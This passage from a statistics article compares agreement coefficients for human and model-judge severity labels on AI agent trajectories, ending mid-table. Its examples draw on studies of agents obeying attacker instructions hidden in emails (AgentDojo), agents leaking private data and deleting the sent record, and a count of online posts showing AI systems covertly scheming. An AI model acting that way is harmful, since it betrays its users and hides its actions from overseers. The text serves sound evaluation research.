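Comparing the coefficients shows what kind of disagreement dominates. From unweighted to linear to quadratic weights, kappa rises from 0.76 to 0.84 to 0.92 in the near-miss table and falls from 0.76 to 0.62 to 0.51 in the far-apart table. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, proves that with three grades, the values always rise or fall in that order unless all three are equal. They rise when annotators avoid confusing distant grades, relative to chance, better than they avoid confusing neighbouring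 ones. The values nearly always rise in practice, and Warrens found only one published table where they fall. A quadratic kappa below the unweighted one is therefore a reason to examine the individual disagreements.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) collected expert judgments of responsibility and blame on 8,800 questions. It reports all three coefficients so that readers can tell whether annotators disagree only about the exact level or are far apart.

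### Weights are value judgements

If "no harm" and "data sent to a stranger" are three grades apart, linear weights treat confusing them as three times as bad as a one-grade mistake, and quadratic weights treat it as nine times as bad. The labels can't show which is right, because a severity scale fixes only the order of the grades. The choice depends on how serious each mistake would be for whoever uses the labels.

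A team can also choose its own weights. Warrens distinguishes scales whose grades all describe some amount of the thing measured, such as low, moderate and high, from scales that start with its absence. Severity scales for agents usually start with absence, since grade 0 means that nothing went wrong. For a three-grade scale of this kind, Domenic Cicchetti proposed weights of 2 for confusing absence with the mildest grade, 3 for confusing it with the most severe, and 1 for confusing the two grades of presence. The extra penalty makes sense if the team will also use the labels to calculate an unsafe rate, since only confusing grade 0 with a higher grade changes that rate.

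Another team might care mostly about harm to outsiders. It could charge 1 for each step on the scale and add 5 whenever only one annotator gives grade 3, so that 2 against 3 costs 6 and 0 against 3 costs 8. These are the results for the invented tables, with Cicchetti's idea extended to four grades:

| Weights | Near-miss table | Far-apart table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary kappa) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
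| Linear | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Quadratic | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Extra penalty between 0 and any harm | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Extra penalty between 3 and anything lower | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Every weighted coefficient ranks the near-miss table higher, but the gap between the tables ranges from 0.14 to 0.41. (Krippendorff's alpha has an ordinal version that takes its distances from how often annotators use each grade, so it needs no hand-set weights.)

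Researchers who choose weights after seeing the labels can pick the ones that give a favorable kappa. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, avoided this by specifying quadratic weights in its rater brief before anyone compared the ratings. Its author and a second rater placed seven items on a four-point scale, matching on five and differing by one step on the other two. Quadratic kappa was 0.74, and the paper also reports a linear kappa of 0.63 and an unweighted kappa of 0.53.

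On the Landis and Koch scale, 0.53 is "moderate" and 0.74 is "substantial", so the label for these seven pairs of ratings depends on the weights. Warrens concludes that one set of verbal bands cannot suit all weighted kappas. The paper that reports the ratings cautions that one more match would have raised its kappa to 0.87, and calls the raw count of matches more transparent at this sample size, which seems right. Weighted kappa with symmetric weights also doesn't show whether one annotator is consistently more lenient. The three coefficients here could come from a table in which both disagreements go the same way, with the author choosing "currently deployable" and the second rater choosing the grade next to it.

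Distance-based weights also require labels that form a single scale. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports weighted kappa for its human annotators but makes an exception for a dimension with the labels "Below Target" and "Above Target". It calls ordinal weighting "not strictly appropriate" there because the labels describe opposite failures rather than the two ends of a quality scale. Agent evaluations have the same problem if one label covers refusing a permitted task, another acting correctly and a third doing something forbidden. These labels are ordered from too cautious to too bold, not by severity. A run that crashed before the agent did anything does not belong on a severity scale.

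### Problems with quadratic weights

Quadratic kappa is the most common weighted version. Much of its appeal comes from a result that Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen published in 1973, which connects it to the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The connection follows from the squares. Treat the grades as numbers, and let the two annotators have means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance c. The average squared difference between their grades is v₁ + v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)² − 2c. Under chance labelling the covariance is zero, so only the last term disappears, and

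quadratic kappa = 2c / [v₁ + v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²].

Weighted kappa with quadratic weights equals the intraclass correlation for a single annotator, apart from a small-sample correction. If one annotator uses each grade as often as the other does, it also equals the Pearson correlation between their scores.

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades the severity of chat models' factual errors on a nine-level scale. For pairs of model judges, quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation are both 0.374, while linear kappa is 0.285. For pairs of human experts, quadratic kappa is 0.65 to 0.66 and the intraclass correlation is 0.66. The model judges' kappa is probably low because they gave quite different scores. Wang suggests that low chance agreement on a nine-level scale depresses kappa, but the matching intraclass correlation makes this unlikely. Wang's headline figure for the humans, 0.85, is the reliability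 of the average of three raters' scores, so it is not comparable with a kappa between two annotators.

Because of this equivalence, quadratic kappa treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although the scale only ranks the grades. It also depends on how much severity varies in the sample, so a few severe cases that both annotators grade the same can raise it even if they agree no better on mild cases. In the near-miss table, for example, leaving out the eight trajectories that both annotators graded 3 would lower quadratic kappa from 0.92 to 0.84, although the annotators would still have the same 20 disagreements over mild cases.

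Quadratic kappa also tends to rise as a scale gets more categories, as Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) showed in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*. Suppose that two annotators' impressions of severity are continuous and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8, and that each annotator divides the trajectories equally among the available grades.

| Number of grades | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
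| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Both rows come from the same underlying impressions. As grades are added, quadratic kappa would approach 0.79, while unweighted kappa would fall towards 0 because exact matches become rare. Linear kappa hardly changes here. Real severity grades are much less evenly spread, but the example still shows that quadratic kappas from seven-grade and four-grade scales should not be compared directly.

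On a scale with an odd number of grades, quadratic kappa can fail to reflect agreement on the middle grade. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) shows that if one annotator uses the lowest grade as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on, then quadratic kappa does not depend on how many items both annotators put in the middle grade. In one example, three tables differ only in that number, which is 0, 21 or 71. Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa is 0.50 in all three tables.

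This happens because, under that condition, the expected squared disagreement depends only on how far each annotator's grades lie from the middle grade. An item that both annotators put in the middle therefore adds nothing to the observed or expected total.

Warrens recommends linear weights to anyone who wants to report a single coefficient for an ordered scale. A good reason to follow this advice for agent severity labels is that linear kappa is a weighted average of the ordinary kappas at each cut-off on the scale, which makes it easier to explain than a ratio of squared differences. The middle-grade problem is probably a weaker reason, since a 0 to 3 scale has no middle grade and severe actions are seldom as common as harmless ones. Quadratic weights are still a sensible choice if confusions between distant grades really are that much worse, but a study should then say so.

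### Within-one agreement and *AgentBoundary*

Within-one agreement, the share of pairs of scores that are at most one grade apart, is a simpler way to allow for small disagreements. It gives neighbouring grades a penalty of 0 and all other disagreements a penalty of 1, and it doesn't correct for chance. It is 100% in the near-miss table and 90% in the far-apart table. Chance alone would give 84% and 76%, so these percentages need to be interpreted as carefully as exact agreement.

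Within-one agreement is most informative when reported with exact agreement, because the difference between them is the share of comparisons exactly one grade apart. In the near-miss table, exact agreement is 10 points lower because every disagreement is one grade apart. In the far-apart table, the two figures are equal because no disagreement is that small.

Yang and colleagues collected 660 human annotations for *AgentBoundary*, the benchmark that scores agents' tool calls from 0 to 3, and had some of the material annotated more than once. On tool-call risk, two humans gave the same score in 91.5% of comparisons and were within one point in 91.7%. So only 0.2% of comparisons were one grade apart, while 8.3% were two or three grades apart. Nearly all the disagreements resemble those in the far-apart table.

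The same annotators also scored helpfulness from 0 to 3. Their scores matched exactly in 49.6% of cases and were within one grade in 68.2%. They disagreed far more often here, but over a third of the disagreements were by only one grade.

Yang and colleagues count neighbouring scores as agreement when they compare humans with the benchmark's automatic judge. They argue that such scores often reflect differences in how strictly raters grade severity rather than in the underlying decision. This is reasonable for many scales, but it hardly applies to the humans' own disagreements on tool risk, because almost none of those were between neighbouring scores.

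A possible cause is the direction of the scale. The questionnaire asks how risky the tool calls were, yet 3 means no risk and 0 means likely severe risk. An annotator who forgot this would give a harmless run 0, three grades below everyone else's score. Other explanations are possible, such as an annotator missing a risky call in a long log, and the full four-by-four table of scores would help distinguish them. If reversed scores were the cause, correcting them would take much less work than rewriting the guidelines.

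The human scores were within one point of the automatic judge's scores 96.7% of the time, which is more often than they were within one point of each other. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge is better than the humans. If most runs are harmless and the judge scores them consistently, a human who is occasionally far off will disagree with the judge only on those occasions, while two such humans will disagree whenever either is far off.

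The published percentages are also consistent with a wide range of weighted kappa values. Suppose the humans used only the scores 0 and 3. With 91.5% agreement, quadratic kappa would be 0.83 if they used the two scores equally often, and −0.04 if they never both gave a 0 to the same run. Most of the agents tested passed the safety check on over 90% of runs, so low scores may well have been rare in the human sample too, which would put kappa nearer the bottom of that range.

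*ICAT* (2026), a test of whether models that simulate the physical world predict accidents correctly, may have a similar pattern. Three annotators judged whether the starting situation and the triggering action were correct, and scored the outcome's severity from 0 to 1. Kappa was 0.93 and 0.89 for the two yes/no labels. Quadratic kappa for outcomes was lower, at 0.72, although the average gap between two outcome scores was only 0.07.

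The small gap probably reflects large disagreements about a few outcomes rather than near misses. The three annotators matched on all the labels for 88% of items. If they could only give the fixed scores defined in the rubric, all their disagreement about outcomes was in the other 12%, where the average gap must have been at least about 0.58. The largest average gap possible among three annotators is 0.67, when two choose one end of the scale and one chooses the other.

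### Severity scores for scheming incidents

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used quadratic kappa to check the scores behind a count of real incidents. They searched posts on X for shared transcripts in which an AI system seemed to be scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend) or doing something related. A language model used a rubric with a maximum score of 9 to grade each post that passed a first screening. A score of 5 requires clear evidence and means that scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. The study counted posts scoring 5 or more as incidents and, after removing duplicates, found 698 between October 2025 and March 2026.

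Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose their model by comparing nine candidates with two expert reviewers on the same 52 posts. Quadratic kappa between the reviewers was 0.70. The human consensus was the average of their two scores, but when the scores were more than two points apart, the reviewers settled on one by discussion. Each model scored the posts three times. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average quadratic kappa of 0.77 against the consensus, which the researchers describe as exceeding human–human agreement.

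That comparison favours the model, because the average of two reviewers is less noisy than either reviewer alone. Suppose a third human reviewer were as reliable as the first two, and all three were equally strict and used the scale equally widely. The formula for quadratic kappa then gives an expected value of about 0.76 between the third reviewer and the average of the first two. The model's 0.77 is therefore about what another competent reviewer would have scored, which is still good enough to justify using it.

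Quadratic weights are less suited to the study's main use of the scores, which is to count posts scoring 5 or higher as incidents. If one reviewer scores a post 4 and the other scores it 5, the penalty is only 1, compared with 36 for scores of 2 and 8, but that one-point difference decides whether the post counts. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so only 182 would have remained if the model had scored every post one point more strictly. The total therefore depends on one-point differences that quadratic kappa barely penalizes, and the kappa of 0.70 does not show how often the reviewers fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

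The mix of posts in the 52-post sample probably also raises the coefficient. Shaffer Shane and colleagues included examples of every behaviour of interest alongside posts with no evidence of scheming, so the scores varied widely. Of the 183,420 posts the model later scored, fewer than one in 200 scored 5 or higher, and quadratic kappa tends to be lower when nearly all the scores are close together.

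The study's other main result, a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents from the first month to the last, is less vulnerable to these problems. The same model scored every post, and its repeated scores for the 52 test posts were nearly identical (quadratic kappa of 0.98). A threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lenient would change every month's count, but it would distort the growth rate only if the share of borderline posts also changed over time.

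## Ordinal alpha and agreement on the rare severe grades

With weighted kappa, someone has to choose how heavily each disagreement counts. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha instead calculates these weights from how often each grade is used. This is less neutral than it sounds, because when nearly every grade is "no harm", disagreements about how severe the harm was hardly affect the result.

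### Three distances

Alpha is 1 − Do / De, and a distance function sets how much each pair of different labels adds to Do and De. Krippendorff gives a squared distance for each kind of data. For two grades *c* and *k*, these are:

- nominal: 0 if the grades match, 1 if they differ
- interval: (c − k)²
- ordinal: (half the labels at *c* + all the labels at grades between them + half the labels at *k*)²

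The nominal distance ignores order. AURA-Eval uses it on an ordered scale, so a one-grade disagreement counts as much as one between the lowest and highest grades. The interval distance gives the same penalties as quadratic kappa and assumes equal steps between grades.

To picture the ordinal distance, sort all the labels in a study from mildest to most severe. Each grade fills a block of places in the line, and the distance between two grades is the number of places from the middle of one block to the middle of the other. In the near-miss table from the previous section, where two annotators graded 200 trajectories, they gave 300 zeros, 60 ones, 24 twos and 16 threes. The distance from 0 to 1 is 150 + 30 = 180, and from 2 to 3 it is 12 + 8 = 20. These are the squared distances:

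| Grades confused | Nominal | Interval | Ordinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,764 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 3,844 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 9 | 58,564 |

Under the ordinal distance, confusing grade 0 with grade 1 carries 81 times the penalty of confusing grade 2 with grade 3, and about eight times the penalty of confusing grade 1 with grade 3. On this scale, confusing 1 with 3 means mistaking a slip the user can undo for private data sent to a stranger. These ratios arise because most trajectories were harmless, not because anyone chose them.

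There is a reasonable case for using only the order of severity grades. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that numerical severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary, and cites a finding that curators of a public database of AI incidents often rate the same incident differently. Ordinal alpha does not assume that the steps between grades are equal, but it still assigns each step a size, based on how often annotators used each grade.

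That makes sense for a ranking, where being tenth means only that nine others placed higher, but it makes less sense for a scale whose grades have fixed definitions. The difference between sending private data to a stranger and losing the user's own files stays the same when the team samples more harmless runs.

### Ordinal alpha on the two tables

The far-apart table has 20 disagreements, like the near-miss table, but they are all between grades 0 and 3 instead of 0 and 1.

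| Statistic | Near-miss table | Far-apart table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal alpha | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Interval alpha | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Interval alpha agrees with quadratic kappa to two decimals. Ordinal alpha ranks the tables in the same order but separates them by only 0.14, compared with 0.41 for quadratic kappa. Quadratic weights penalize a 0–3 confusion nine times as heavily as a 0–1 confusion, but under the ordinal distance the ratio is only about 1.8, because the many zeros account for most of the distance from 0 to any other grade.

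This gap shrinks as harm becomes rarer. If each table gains 800 trajectories that both annotators grade 0, ordinal alpha is 0.80 for the near-miss table and 0.78 for the far-apart table, while quadratic kappa is 0.93 and 0.59. Under the ordinal distance, a 0–3 confusion then counts only 13% more than a 0–1 confusion. If the annotators had recorded only harm or no harm, alpha would be 0.79 for both tables. So at low base rates, ordinal alpha computed from graded labels is little more than a safe/unsafe coefficient.

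A study should name the distance along with the coefficient. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and 12 items, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. Naming the distance correctly takes some care because at least one R package uses the interval distance by default, even for ordinal data. On the near-miss table, that default would lead a study to report an ordinal alpha of 0.92 when the correct value is 0.79.

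### AC2

AC2 is Gwet's weighted version of AC1. It gives each pair of grades a credit between 0 and 1, and Po is the average credit over all items, as in weighted kappa. With *q* grades, pooled rates π for each grade, and *T* for the sum of all q² credits,

Pe = T / [q(q − 1)] × the sum of π(1 − π) over the grades.

If only exact matches earn credit, *T* equals *q* and this is AC1's formula. The weights leave AC1's disputed chance model in place.

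On a four-grade scale with quadratic credit, the credits for the 16 pairs of grades add up to 11.56. For the near-miss table, Pe is 11.56 / 12 × 0.41 = 0.39 and Po is 0.99, which gives an AC2 of 0.98. The far-apart table has an AC2 of 0.83. Two annotators who assigned grades at random, at the rates in each table, would have AC2 values of 0.78 and 0.66 respectively.

AC2 differs from kappa only in Pe, the agreement expected by chance. In *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients*, a guide to his R package, Gwet (2019) applies quadratic weights to ratings from six raters. The weighted observed agreement, Po, is 0.854 for both coefficients. Pe is 0.806 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.718 for AC2, which gives a kappa of 0.25 and an AC2 of 0.48.

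AC2 also needs a choice of weights. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Data*, a chapter of his handbook, Gwet says that there is no recipe for choosing the best ones. For purely ordinal grades, he allows only what he calls ordinal weights, because the others depend on subtracting grades. Unlike Krippendorff's ordinal distance, these weights depend on how many grades a disagreement spans, not on how often annotators use those grades. On a three-grade scale, a disagreement between adjacent grades gets a partial credit of two thirds, compared with one half under linear weights.

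AC2 can depend on grades that nobody used, even after the type of weight is chosen. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* uses a scale from 0 to IV, but no image in the analysis received III or IV. A one-grade disagreement received a credit of 0.9375 on the full scale and 0.75 on the grades in use, so the study calculated AC2 both ways. On the far-apart table, adding a grade 4 that neither annotator chose would raise AC2 from 0.83 to 0.91, but quadratic kappa and ordinal alpha would not change.

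Bernbeck, Ramalho and colleagues (2026), in *PrivDev*, report ordinal alpha and AC2 for the same judgments, which concern privacy software rather than agent actions. Nine annotators judged 79 mappings from kinds of data found in source code to standard privacy categories. They could call a mapping correct, too narrow, too broad or wrong, and 79% of their verdicts were "correct". Ten of the mappings involved data that EU law specially protects.

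| Statistic | All 79 mappings | Ten specially protected mappings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.251 | 0.056 |
| AC2 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Before annotation started, Bernbeck and colleagues set a threshold of 0.70 for both percent agreement and AC2, and the mappings met it. They attribute the low alpha (0.056) to the high-agreement, low-kappa paradox, although they accept that the value reflects real disagreement.

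Alpha and AC2 can be used together to calculate the AC2 that annotators would have reached by choosing verdicts at random, at the same rates. According to the paper, both coefficients use the same distances, so their observed disagreement is the same. Alpha divides it by the disagreement that random verdicts would produce, and AC2 divides it by 1 − Pe. The ratio (1 − AC2) / (1 − alpha) is therefore the amount by which the AC2 of random verdicts would fall below 1. For all 79 mappings this is 0.123 / 0.749 = 0.16, so random verdicts would reach an AC2 of about 0.84, well above the threshold. For the ten specially protected mappings they would reach 0.87, compared with 0.877 for the real annotators.

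The percent agreement threshold was only a slightly better test. Random verdicts at these rates would match 64% to 67% of the time.

### A high coefficient from the harmless cases

Suppose two annotators grade 1,000 trajectories from 0 to 4. (These numbers are invented too.) Both grade the same 900 trajectories 0. They also agree that the other 100 did serious harm, but each decides between 3 and 4 by tossing a coin:

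| | Second annotator: 0 | Second annotator: 3 | Second annotator: 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| First annotator: 3 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| First annotator: 4 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

On the 100 harmful trajectories, they match half the time, exactly as often as chance predicts, and kappa is 0. Over the whole set, the same grades give these results:

| Statistic | All 1,000 trajectories |
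| --- | --- |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.73 |
| Linear kappa | 0.92 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.98 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.996 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.997 |

Anyone reading 0.98 would probably conclude that the severity grades are reliable, when the annotators cannot tell the two severe grades apart at all.

The calculation of quadratic kappa shows why. The expected squared disagreement, De, is 2.255, of which 2.25 comes from chance confusions between 0 and a severe grade. The annotators made no such confusions. Chance confusions between 3 and 4 contribute the other 0.005, about 0.2% of the total. The observed disagreement is 0.05, ten times that contribution, because the annotators split on half the harmful trajectories, while random grading over the whole set would seldom give the same trajectory two severe grades. But 0.05 is only about 2% of De.

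Linear kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at each cut-off on the scale, so its value of 0.92 can be broken down by cut-off. Since nobody used grades 1 and 2, the cut-offs at 1, 2 and 3 all divide the trajectories into the same 900 harmless and 100 harmful ones. Each of these three cut-offs has a kappa of 1, and together they get 85% of the weight. The cut-off at 4 gets the other 15%.

The coefficients correctly measure agreement across the whole scale. The annotators' grades carry a lot of information about how bad a randomly chosen trajectory was, but nearly all of it is about whether there was any harm. Someone who wants to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4, perhaps to decide which incidents to report to a regulator, needs a separate measure of agreement on that distinction.

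### Severity agreement among the unsafe cases

The obvious remedy is to leave out the harmless trajectories:

1. Keep only the trajectories that both annotators graded 1 or higher.
2. Make a new table of their grades, with new marginals.
3. Calculate weighted or unweighted kappa from that table.
4. Report how many trajectories remain, and how many dropped out because only one annotator graded them 0.

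For the 1,000 trajectories, this gives a kappa of 0, which the whole-scale statistics obscured. It fails badly on the near-miss and far-apart tables. In both, 40 trajectories remain, and kappa is 1 because the annotators agreed on the grade of each one.

In the far-apart table, one or both annotators reported private data going to a stranger in 28 trajectories. The calculation omits 20 of these because the other annotator saw no harm. Selecting only trajectories that both annotators call unsafe removes the worst possible disagreements about severity, in which one of the grades is 0. The fourth step shows that 20 trajectories were removed, but not how serious they were.

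Selection also makes comparisons between annotators unreliable. Suppose a team checks two model judges against the same person. One judge flags only blatant harm, so its severity grades are compared with the person's only on blatant cases. The other also catches subtler harm, so its comparison includes cases that are harder to grade. The first judge could easily get the higher severity kappa while being much less useful.

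Keeping every trajectory that at least one annotator flagged restores the missing cases. On these 60 trajectories, quadratic kappa is 0.79 for the near-miss table and −0.29 for the far-apart table. But this rule errs in the opposite direction, because it removes every trajectory that both annotators graded 0, so a 0 can only appear in a disagreement. Someone other than the two annotators could choose a better set. For instance, an earlier reviewer could pick out likely unsafe trajectories for both annotators to grade, with 0 still allowed.

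Whichever rule a team uses, kappa on the unsafe cases has its own base-rate problem if nearly all of them have the same grade.

### Positive agreement at each cut-off

The other remedy keeps all the trajectories and turns the scale into a series of yes/no questions. For each grade *g* above 0:

1. Count a trajectory as positive for an annotator who graded it *g* or higher.
2. Calculate positive agreement from these yes/no labels, and report the counts behind it.

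In the far-apart table, both annotators graded 8 trajectories 3, and each gave a 3 to 10 others that the second annotator of the pair graded 0. Positive agreement at grade 3 is therefore 16 / 36 = 0.44. These are the results for all three constructed sets:

| Cut-off | Near-miss table | Far-apart table | 1,000 trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or higher | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 or higher | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
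| 3 or higher | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.50 |

The near-miss and far-apart tables are identical at the first cut-off, which only separates harm from no harm. At the grade 3 cut-off, they differ as much as they should. Trajectories that one annotator graded 0 stay in the analysis, so the selection problem does not arise.

Each row also corresponds to a decision someone might base on the labels. If a team investigates every trajectory graded 3 or higher, the third row shows how much the list of investigations depends on who graded the trajectories. Calculating the figures doesn't require choosing weights, and adding harmless trajectories to the sample doesn't change them.

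The 0.50 in the last column matches the rate expected by chance, so it is not evidence of partial agreement on grade 4. The annotators chose between 3 and 4 at random, and each gave a 4 to 50% of the trajectories that both consider harmful. Kappa at this cut-off is 0.47 over all 1,000 trajectories only because neither annotator gave a 4 to a harmless trajectory.

So the cut-offs reveal the problem in the far-apart table but not the coin tosses, and kappa among the unsafe cases does the reverse. A team with a full table of grades can calculate both in a few minutes. When the severe grades are rare, the table itself may be the clearest report, since its rows and columns for those grades contain only a handful of trajectories.

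### Grading AgentDojo episodes by severity

The same pattern appears in published data from Owiredu-Ashley's July 2026 study, which uses a scale from L0 (no harm) to L6 (an escalating chain). The episodes come from AgentDojo, a simulated workspace for testing whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails and files they read.

A program graded each episode first. It looked up whether each tool call was reversible, reached other people or gave someone new access, and checked whether its arguments served the attacker's goal. Three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then graded 188 episodes from a plain account of the tool calls, without seeing the program's grade or each other's. The sample contained all 94 episodes the program had graded above L0 and 94 chosen at random from those it had graded L0.

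Ordinal alpha among the judges was 0.91. Their grades matched the program's in 86% to 97% of episodes, and quadratic kappa against the program ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. Owiredu-Ashley takes this as evidence that the scale is well defined, because the judges recovered it without seeing the terms the program used.

The mix of grades makes that conclusion doubtful. The program counted 94 harmful episodes, with 11 at L3, 79 at L4, one at L5 and three at L6. At those rates, about 97% of the disagreement expected by chance in ordinal alpha comes from confusing L0 with a higher grade. The 0.91 is therefore good evidence that the judges agree on which episodes were harmful, but very weak evidence that they agree on how harmful those episodes were.

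A judge that recognised every harmful episode but graded all of them L4 would use only two of the seven grades. It would still match the program on 92% of episodes, more often than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its quadratic kappa would be 0.98, higher than that of any of the three actual judges.

The real judges came close to this at the top of the scale. All three gave L4 to every episode that the program had graded L6, so alpha among the judges counts those episodes as perfect agreement. Adding the program as a fourth annotator raised alpha slightly, to 0.92, even though it disagreed with every judge on every L6. Positive agreement at each cut-off shows this disagreement much more clearly. Between any judge and the program, it is 0 at L6 and at most 0.40 at L5 or above, because a judge can match the program on at most one of the four episodes the program graded that high.

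Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the judges fail to recognise escalation and that the program is still needed to detect it. The instructions may also be at fault. The prompt included the full scale but told the judges to score "the single worst outcome" that the agent caused, and an L6 is a sequence of outcomes. In the study's example, the agent sends content to an outside address and then deletes the sent record. Sending it is L4 and deleting an email is only L3 in the study's table of tools, so a judge could reasonably treat this as a drop in severity. A clearer definition of L6 might remove the disagreement without any change to the judges.

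Three L6 episodes are too few to tell these explanations apart. All 94 harmful episodes also came from one agent model, GPT-4o mini, under one kind of attack in one set of office tasks. Owiredu-Ashley is the study's only author, and no human annotators graded the episodes, so the reference for every comparison is a set of rules that nobody else has checked against their own reading of the logs. Having two people grade even the 15 harmful episodes outside L4 would have shown whether different readers interpret the finer grades the same way.

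## Which actions and trajectories are labelled twice

Owiredu-Ashley's comparison used equal numbers of harmful and harmless episodes. Harm was rarer in the full set of runs, so the judges' agreement there could have been quite different. What counts as one item and which items get a second label are decided before labelling starts, and these decisions can change a coefficient more than the choice of formula does.

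### Trajectories and steps

Annotators can label a whole trajectory or each step in it, where a step is one action by the agent. In an invented example, two annotators read the same 100 trajectories, each 50 steps long. Each annotator flags 20 trajectories as unsafe and marks one unsafe step in every trajectory they flag. Both annotators flag 15 of the same trajectories, and in 9 of those 15 they mark the same step.

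| | Trajectories | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both unsafe | 15 | 9 |
| Only first annotator | 5 | 11 |
| Only second annotator | 5 | 11 |
| Both safe | 75 | 4,969 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 99.6% |
| Positive agreement | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Percent agreement rises because the table now includes thousands of steps that nobody would flag. Kappa falls because the annotators marked different steps in six trajectories, and each of these counts as one agreement at the trajectory level but two disagreements at the step level.

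A finer unit can raise kappa. If the annotators had marked the same step in all 15 shared trajectories, step-level kappa would have been 0.75, higher than the trajectory-level 0.69, because the chance correction takes away less when flags are rarer.

Splitting the logs more finely would not matter much either. If each trajectory had 100 steps and the flags stayed the same, kappa would still be 0.45, since it is already almost equal to positive agreement. *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives this limit for tables in which all the disagreements go one way. (The 5,000 steps are also not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, since they come from only 100 runs.)

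The right unit to label depends on what the labels are for. Calculating an unsafe rate per run requires trajectory labels, and the rate doesn't change if two annotators objected to different steps. A monitor meant to stop an agent before it does damage requires step labels, and for that purpose the 0.69 overstates agreement.

A trajectory is often labelled unsafe if any of its steps is unsafe, which makes the label sensitive to the trajectory's length. An annotator who wrongly flags one safe step in 500 would mislabel about 1% of safe five-step trajectories and nearly 10% of safe 50-step ones.

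### Measuring the distance between steps

Step-level kappa does not account for the distance between marked steps. If one annotator flags the step where the agent drafts a forbidden email and the other flags the next step, where the agent sends it, the disagreement lowers kappa as much as if they had marked steps at opposite ends of the log.

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 204 trajectories of agents operating Android phones. Each trajectory has a safe or unsafe label, and the unsafe ones also have a mark at the first unsafe step. To test the labels, two annotators independently judged a random 20% of the trajectories. Kappa for the safe/unsafe label was 0.78. For the first unsafe step, the paper reports the average distance between the annotators' marks, which was 0.41 steps.

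Reporting separate figures for whether something went wrong and where it did is more useful than reporting one step-level kappa. The second figure needs to be compared with chance, because most of these trajectories have only 5 to 12 steps. Two people who each picked a step at random would be about 2.3 steps apart on average in a seven-step trajectory, and about 17 in a 50-step one. So 0.41 steps is a good result, but less impressive than it would be for long trajectories.

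The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across trajectories. A fifth of the benchmark is about 41 trajectories, of which roughly 20 would be unsafe, so the errors add up to about eight steps. That could be eight trajectories off by one step each or a single trajectory off by eight. Reporting the share of exact matches would distinguish these cases. The average also excludes any trajectory that either annotator considered safe throughout, because a distance can be calculated only when both marked a step.

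The kappa of 0.78 was measured on material that favours agreement. Sun and colleagues built the benchmark from 102 unsafe and 102 safe trajectories. Annotators had first removed runs that were incomplete, contained personal information or had no clearly definable unsafe behaviour, leaving only about 18%. Some difficulty remains because 51 of the safe trajectories are corrected versions of unsafe ones and look very similar to them.

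The kappa is reasonable evidence that the benchmark's own labels are repeatable. It is weak evidence about labels on ordinary phone logs, where unsafe runs are rarer and nobody has removed the unclear ones. In the earlier example of annotators with fixed error rates, kappa fell from 0.78 at a base rate of 50% to 0.27 at 1%.

### Why studies add unsafe cases

Samples are built this way because random sampling finds few unsafe trajectories. If 1% of trajectories are unsafe, a random sample of 400 contains about four, and a single disputed flag could change kappa a lot. Finding 100 unsafe trajectories by random sampling would require two people to read about 10,000 trajectories.

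Teams use a filter, such as a model judge or a keyword search, and label a larger share of what it flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends stratified sampling, which fixes how many items to draw from each group, so that annotators see enough rare and serious cases. It adds that any total meant to represent deployment has to be reweighted by how often each group occurs in deployment.

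### Weighting the sample back

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 trajectories and a filter flags 200. Two annotators each label all 200, plus 200 drawn at random from the other 9,800. Each unflagged trajectory in the sample represents 9,800 / 200 = 49 trajectories, while each flagged one represents only itself.

| | Flagged by the filter | Not flagged | Raw total | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
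| Both unsafe | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
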